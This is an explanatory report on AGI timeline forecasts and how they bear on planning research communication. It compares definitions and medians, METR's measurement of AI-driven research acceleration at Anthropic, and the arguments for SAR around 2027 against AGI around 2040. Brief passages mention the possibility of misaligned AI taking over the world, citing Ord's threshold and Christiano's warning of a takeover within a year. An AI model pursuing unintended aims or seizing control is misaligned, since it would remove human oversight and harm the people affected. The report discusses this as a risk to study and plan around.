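# AGI Timelines Around 2040 and Planning for Research and Its Communication

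## What AGI forecasts measure and why research plans depend on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. People disagree about whether it already exists. Among those who think it does not, forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to well past 2050. This range matters for research planning because much of what scientists and their funders begin now will still be running, or only starting to produce results, in the second half of the 2030s.

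Suppose a foundation must decide in December 2026 whether to fund a journal platform or a data archive through the end of 2036. If AI can do most research by 2030, machines may write, check and read most of what passes through the platform for more than half of that period, and tools designed around human editors could be obsolete before they are finished. If AI reaches that point in 2050, the foundation can plan for the usual problems of infrastructure, such as who will maintain it after the funding ends. The choice therefore depends partly on the date, but forecasts from 2026 alone include 2027, 2038, 2040 and 2050, all from people with a serious claim to expertise.

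### Four dates for four events

The 2050 forecast comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel considered an AI system that is commercially available, so a model that a company keeps to itself does not count. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would first exist.

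The 2027 date is for a much narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. SAR is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition doesn't require the system to be on sale, to be cheap or to have any knowledge of law or chemistry. The group also forecasts dates for less and more advanced milestones. Its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concentrates on the less advanced Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is more advanced than SAR. It is better than top human experts at virtually all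 cognitive tasks, which is closer to what most people mean by "AGI".

The event forecast for 2040 is the automation of jobs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that 2040 is the median forecast for "full automation" of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. A year and a half earlier, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) had put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. Forecasters like remote work as a test because all of a remote worker's inputs and outputs pass through a computer, so the forecast doesn't depend on robotics. The test can still cause confusion, because a job can be automatable for years before any employer automates it. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, asked when 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote would be automatable.

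The 2038 date comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), which is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued aims its makers did not intend. Ord chose this threshold for planners, because most people would want their plans to pay off before the likely serious disruption that follows it. Others define transformative AI more strictly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a 2016 definition that required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which later writers often turned into a tenfold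 acceleration of economic growth.

Sarma and colleagues offer a way to sort such forecasts into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms put it into products and working routines. Later, its effects become measurable in productivity, employment or national security. SAR belongs wholly to the first stage. The system the Forecasting Research Institute describes must be on sale but need not be widely used. Ord's threshold belongs to the last stage. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

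Differences in definition do not explain the whole spread in forecasts. The three forecasters in *AI Timelines* answered an identical question about remote jobs, each after at least hundreds of hours of work, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Two of them met again in a conversation that Patel recorded in November 2026. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it at more than 50%. They disagree about how AI develops, but by much less than a comparison of 2027 with 2040 suggests.

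Some people say AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition or a test. By some older definitions, AGI arrived earlier. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article also from September 2026, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared AGI present in 2023 because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They used the term to mean breadth of ability, with little regard for level of skill. By that standard the first language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator,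 which is superhuman at a narrow task. Other veterans of the field quoted by Musser say current models are not AGI because they still learn too inefficiently or lack a creative spark.

For the foundation, the definition of AGI matters less than which event would spoil the investment or multiply its value. A journal platform is affected when AI systems are doing research in ordinary university departments. One company automating its own laboratory is a separate event, though it may make that wider change come sooner.

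### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A full timeline gives a probability for each year, and the single dates people quote summarize those probabilities. The timeline below is an invented example.

| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
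| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 9% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 40% |
| 2032 | 6% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034 to 2040 | 3% in each year | 72% by the end of 2040 |
| 2041 to 2055 | 1.2% in each year | 90% by the end of 2055 |
| After 2055, or never | 10% in total | |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2029, with a 12% chance. Another 12% of the probability falls before 2029, and the remaining 76% is spread over the decades after it. The median, the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is therefore later, at 2033. Any forecast with an early peak and a long right tail has its mode before its median. The 80% interval runs from 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 10%, to 2055, when it reaches 90%, leaving a 20% chance outside that range.

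The foundation should look first at the right-hand column, where the running total is 60% by the end of 2036, when its ten-year grant ends. That leaves a 40% chance that the milestone won't be reached during the grant. The foundation couldn't work out either probability from the years 2029 and 2033 alone.

A long tail can also make a forecaster appear to be acting in bad faith. Suppose 2033 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The original forecast placed 49% of its probability after 2033, and half of that is not reached until 2043. The median therefore moves ten years later, even though the forecaster's opinions about how AI develops have not changed.

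Real forecasts have this shape too. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for AI at the level of top experts peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.) *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made Kokotajlo widely known, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and readers could mistake the year in its title for a median. Seven months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord's own forecast is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years out, so a planner who writes down only "2038" leaves out most of what Ord believes.

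Many published dates, including the panel's 2050, are also conditional forecasts, which hold only if something else is true. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%. This figure is approximate because medians taken across many people do not multiply exactly, but it puts the panel's even-odds date for AGI later than 2050.

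For the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Lifland and colleagues make a different assumption, that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. This also makes their dates earlier than they would otherwise be. The group settled on an assumption of this kind only in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that, until then, the group's supplementary materials had implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. A foundation that thinks governments or companies may slow AI down should expect later dates than these forecasts give.

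### Research communication and its lead times

Both of the foundation's options belong to research communication, which covers everything that gets findings from researchers to the people who use them. The most familiar part is papers, which appear in journals or as preprints, versions posted before a journal has accepted them. In peer review, other specialists check a paper, usually before publication. Shared data and code let others repeat an analysis or build on it. Archives keep all of this findable and readable after the authors have moved on, which means paying for storage, cataloguing and the conversion of old file formats more or less indefinitely. Explanation to policymakers and the public includes briefings, assessment reports, journalism and books. These parts take very different amounts of time, so by a given date for AGI, some will have barely begun and others will have long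 since served their purpose.

A planner needs to compare a timeline with a project's lead time, which runs from the start of the project until it has its intended effect. This is usually longer than the time it takes to produce the work. Forethought puts the lead time of a book at about five years. The author has to plan the book, get a contract and write it, the publisher needs time to release it, and it then takes another year or more for enough people to read it to make a difference. A book started in December 2026 would have its effect around the end of 2031.

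Other common projects have typical timelines, accurate to within a year or so, that vary by field and country. Once the research is done, a journal paper often takes most of a year to go from submission to publication, and sometimes much longer. A research grant typically funds three to five years of work, but the applicant may wait half a year or more for a decision, and the most important papers tend to appear near the end of the award or after it. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and about five or six in the United States. A doctorate meant to produce a thesis has its effect at the end of that time, while one meant to train a researcher is only beginning to have its effect. Founding a new field takes longer still. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

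An archive is an exception to this pattern. Its lead time is short in one sense, since it can take deposits within a year or two of its first funding. But people pay for archives to serve readers decades away, and on nearly any of the forecasts above, most of those readers will live after AGI, if it comes at all. The journal platform, by contrast, has to justify its cost mainly within the ten years.

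Even quick forms of communication can fall behind a fast-moving subject. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment by a large group of experts, appeared in January 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two interim updates, that October and November, because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for a yearly schedule. Their own review had the same problem. While they were drafting it with the help of language models, four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days, between mid-November and mid-December 2025.

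### Why so many plans assume the 2040s

Long-range plans that name a date for AGI have often chosen one in the 2040s, probably because of the large surveys of AI researchers made before 2025. Respondents in the 2022 and 2023 surveys estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted by Forethought. Sarma and colleagues report a median answer of 2060 in the first survey and 2047 in the second. In an influential 2020 model, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when the computing power available for AI would match anchors such as the capacity of the human brain, and reached a similar median of around 2050. For a twenty-year research strategy drafted in 2024, 2047 was among the most respectable estimates available, because it was based on answers from thousands of researchers who had presented work at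 the field's main conferences.

Still, 2047 was a poor start date to use, because a median puts half of the probability before that year, and the 80% interval for the combined answers ran from years to centuries. The wording of the question also mattered. When the 2023 survey asked about the "full automation of labor" instead of every task, the median rose to 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but they also list the gap among the effects of framing. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task better and more cheaply would need another seven decades to do every job.

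The respondents were also answering in 2023, when AI did very little of the work of improving AI. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 mainly because of new estimates that AI now does a good deal of that work.

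## The case for AGI within a few years

The argument for an early date starts from the fact that AI is learning to do AI research. Researchers write code, choose experiments, run them and interpret the results, nearly all of it on a computer. If AI systems take over enough of this work, AI will improve faster, the improved systems will take over more of it, and progress that people expected to take decades could take a few years. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, outside evaluators published measurements from inside a leading AI company that suggest an early form of it is under way, and several prominent forecasters revised their predicted dates within two weeks.

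### How AI research could speed itself up

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, or compute. They can also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means getting more capability out of the same compute. By one widely used estimate, efficiency triples every year, so developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace the loop through this quantity. A more capable model adds to the research effort by doing work that people would otherwise do. The extra effort leads to efficiency improvements sooner. Those improvements make the next model more capable still, and it adds even more to the research effort.

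Such a loop can fade out as easily as it can take off. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength by multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research, meaning how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency, given that ideas become harder to find.
2. How much research effort rises when models become more capable.
3. How much more capable models become when efficiency rises.

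If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no researchers or chips. If it is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades.

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. On these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. They stress that the inputs are very uncertain and that the 9% seems to be rising.

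A loop of strength 0.6 would still raise the pace of progress to about two and a half times its old level, where it would settle. Suppose that new staff and new computers alone would produce one unit of algorithmic progress a year. The better models that result would add 0.6 of a unit, the improvement from that would add another 0.36, and so on, to a total of 2.5 units. So a company that is moving twice as fast as before can't tell from the speed-up alone whether its loop will compound or level off. That depends on whether the loop keeps getting stronger. People who expect AGI soon think it will, because when a model does half of a researcher's job, the work still has to wait for the researcher to do the rest, and that delay would disappear once a model could do the whole job.

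The loop can compound only if nothing else runs short. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, compute for experiments, compute to run the AI researchers, and training data as possible bottlenecks. They also describe a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up only part of the process. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until something improves the other step. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. If a program already runs its chips at 50% of their possible speed, further optimization can at most double that speed.

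### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The forecasters changed their forecasts because of measurements that METR published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff in about fifteen sessions and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

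METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

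The scores of models that Anthropic has not released make it hard to argue that the trend is unchanged apart from one jump at the release of Claude Mythos. Someone looking only at public models could see it that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

When METR included models from all developers, however, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading. METR did not determine which explanation is right, but 1.4 is a better-supported figure for the industry than 2.

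METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors helped in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. The models still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

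Outsiders can see a benchmark trend but must take METR's word for the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which outsiders would need to judge whether the loop is about to compound.

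Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to print. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Still, there is little sign that Anthropic was exaggerating. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's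 models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

METR measured how fast models improve, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, looks at how much of the daily work of research OpenAI's agents can do. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

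Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run a finished model (inference). The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up as much as $23,000 of agent use in a day.

The 46% success rate does not mean that AI can do 46% of AI research. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they think an agent has a chance at, and a research project consists of hundreds of such tasks plus the decisions that connect them. The trend is also more impressive than it looks, because people tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate. In September, OpenAI had reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and was making strong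 progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It cautioned in the same post that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The overall pace depends on software improvements and training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

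Software improvements in turn need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so a gain of two to three times requires labour to be four to nine times faster. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, labour would have to be roughly 10 times faster. Each researcher would in effect have ten working days per calendar day, which is worth far more than ten times the staff.

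Few people had expected such a large speed-up so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, after excluding the part of METR's doubling that other factors explain. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group responded with five simple extrapolations and a revised run of its full model, each giving a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

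| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rise in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Staff uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
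| Davidson's toy model | A simple account of software improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The extrapolation extends recent progress in a straight line to estimate when AI's taste will be good enough for SAR. It assumes progress won't speed up, so if the loop does strengthen, that point should come sooner. The forecasters give two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the model's settings and one that doesn't.

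The staff uplift method is easiest to follow in the group's August version, for a less advanced milestone, the Automated Coder. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds people up, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, until May 2028. The November version, for SAR, also gives a date in 2028. Lifland and colleagues think the excess may grow faster than steady doubling, which would make the date earlier, and that staff may overstate their uplift, which would make it later.

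For the third method, they extended a graph Anthropic had released showing how the company's research tasks have moved from lower to higher levels of automation. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd independently did the same and projected that Claude would lead research within the company by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The two forecasts would tend to agree because they extend the same graph.

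The method based on ECI points starts from the observation that each point now seems to add more to research speed than the last. It gives two dates, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago. If staff reports are right, AI was already helping somewhat and the effect has grown gradually, which gives December 2027. If AI was hardly helping, the whole speed-up has happened within twelve months, and the steeper trend gives July.

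In Tom Davidson's toy model, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in about a year, and SAR would have to come first. But this result holds only if software improvements can sustain the acceleration without extra hardware. Davidson's model therefore assumes what Cunningham and colleagues call a loop strength above 1, which is the point in dispute.

The full AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, varying assumptions such as how quickly ideas run out. In November the forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 at that date. Half of those runs reached SAR by February 2027, partly because in a typical remaining run, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median researcher. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

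This is the weakest of the six results, even though it comes from the most detailed model. The model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance at best, so something in it was probably wrong, and the few runs that survive the filter may match the evidence by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The other five results are not independent evidence either, since all of the data come from METR's report or from Anthropic and its staff. Still, their dates fall within about a year of one another despite different assumptions, and most of the methods leave out any further speed-up.

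After weighing all this, the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, the milestone nearer to AGI in the ordinary sense, will arrive before 2028. So although they expect an intelligence explosion next year, they think it roughly as likely as not that AGI will arrive in 2028 or later. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Cotra, Christiano and Patel

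Cotra's 2020 model had a median of around 2050. Cotra now works at METR, though not on the Anthropic assessment, and calls that assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This claim is conditional and Cotra puts no probability on it, so it shouldn't go into a table of median dates. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already met its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently.

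Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. In talks and an interview in November, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. His claim that a takeover is possible within a year describes a risk, so his median date for AGI could still be some way beyond that.

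Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In the November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still describes current systems as worse than people at almost everything. Patel has in mind a later model, perhaps two generations on, that becomes good at machine learning research and then makes as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

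Cotra thinks the loop is already running at Anthropic, and that whether it will compound is still an open question. Christiano thinks it might, and is confident enough of that to want development stopped. Patel thinks the model that closes the loop does not exist yet, which puts the date two or three years later than the AI Futures Project's. Mowshowitz falls between Patel and that group, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also warns planners against assuming there is more time than this, and against having no fallback if there is.

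### Objections and replies

**People are bad at judging how much AI helps them.** In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. AI made them about 20% slower, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). A follow-up with newer tools had sampling problems because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least.

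Reports from inside Anthropic deserve similar caution. In a spring 2026 survey, staff reported a median productivity gain of fourfold, and some answers to informal polls in October were as high as twelvefold. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report in May, learned little from a survey of staff there because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, called a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

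Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much researchers' output would rise if they produced eight times as much code (Kwa 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight, in a standard economic model. The result barely changes if code and other work are assumed to be poor substitutes for each other. If AI writes longer code for the same result, the gain drops to about 2, based on METR's rough estimate of that effect. Kwa settled on 2.5 and used a formula from Greenblatt to calculate that the overall pace of research would double when the gain reached 3.5.

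All this weakens the staff uplift method and part of the ECI one. It weakens METR's main finding much less, because that finding is based on model performance rather than people's impressions of their own productivity. METR gave the October polls little weight. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain some staff report, but Cotra derived it from the benchmark trend. Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower than Cotra's 10 mostly because Kwa requires only the pace of research to double, while Cotra requires capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast. Cotra also accounts for ideas running out.

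**Compute will hold the researchers back.** An AI researcher still has to test its ideas, and tests take chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and only 10% into the final training of products. If research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportion, many more ideas will achieve little without more compute. Nobody knows how far ideas can substitute for experiments. Two members of the Cunningham group tried to estimate this in 2025 and got inconclusive results.

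Defenders of an early date reply that METR's measurements already include the effects of any such shortage, and the pace still doubled. They can add that compute triples every year by Kwa's figures, which by itself raises the total input to research by about 1.6 times. A loop too weak to keep going on fixed hardware might still reach SAR on growing hardware, and the 2027 forecasts require it to last only another year or so.

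This reply works well for 2026 but less well for later years, because a shortage of one input limits progress more as the other becomes plentiful. Part of the recent speed-up may also be unrepeatable. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and a share can't keep growing at that rate. Some of the apparent improvement in AI researchers may therefore come from running many more of them rather than better ones, and adding more will soon mean taking chips away from experiments.

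**AI does well only where a computer can check the answer.** Every benchmark in AECI has verifiable tasks, and METR warns that the results may not carry over to less structured work. Deciding which research is worth doing is some of the least structured work there is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this by having models choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs, all for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it.

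With only 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so the difference between 60% and 50% is weak evidence, as is one model's score below 50%. The lack of any visible improvement is more striking, because models became much better over the same period at nearly everything a computer can grade. It is hard to reconcile with the filtered AI Futures Model, where AI typically had a median researcher's taste by September. Opinions about safety proposals may be a poor guide to skill at making models more capable, where an experiment soon shows who was right. But a researcher with poor taste needs more experiments to find a good idea, and so uses more of the already scarce compute.

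Patel gives the fullest reply on this point. Developers can measure progress in AI research by testing how well a new model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods invented for one narrow purpose also tend to work widely. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. Patel's examples show that some good measures exist, but not that they cover what a doctor or a manager does.

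Wu also argues that such measures depend on data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine learning researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so an automated researcher might do it too. But the result concerns general text and doesn't show whether a model can acquire a lawyer's judgement without lawyers to provide and grade the examples. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI becomes superhuman at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in other practical work. In that case, a company could have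 its SAR in 2027 and still not have TED-AI years later.

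## The case for a date around 2040 or later

A forecaster can accept everything METR measured at Anthropic and still expect AGI around 2040, because the measurements cover only one company's software research. AGI in the ordinary sense also requires competence in hundreds of occupations for which nobody has a good test. Ege Erdil restated a median of 2040 three weeks after METR's report came out, but most of the other well-known late forecasts predate the report. The oldest include the large surveys of AI researchers and a forecast by Samotsvety (2023), a group whose track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year.

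| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Median | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2041 | Average of eight forecasters' medians |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Combined answers of thousands of researchers |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | Personal judgement, based on the spread of expert opinion |
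| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Median answer |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Median answer |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Personal judgement, worked out in 2025 from trends in revenue and computing power |

### What a median of 2050 implies for 2039

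The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's definition of AGI compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI.

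The experts' other dates, like the 2050 median, assume that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. The chance of that is 80%, so multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' forecasts imply about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. If their overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a median of 2047, so their overall chance reaches 40% that year, three years before the experts' does.

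These products are approximate, because the median panellist on one question may not be the median panellist on the other. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does arrive this century, at 30%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are about 29%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 29%. The real error is probably smaller, since people who are confident of AGI this century will mostly also expect it sooner.

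The question's wording probably matters more, because it concerns the panel's agreement, which a later survey can check, rather than AGI itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised an earlier LEAP question of this type. It argued that even someone who reasons perfectly would give different numbers for the chance of an event and the chance that a panel will report it. LEAP's team corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood.

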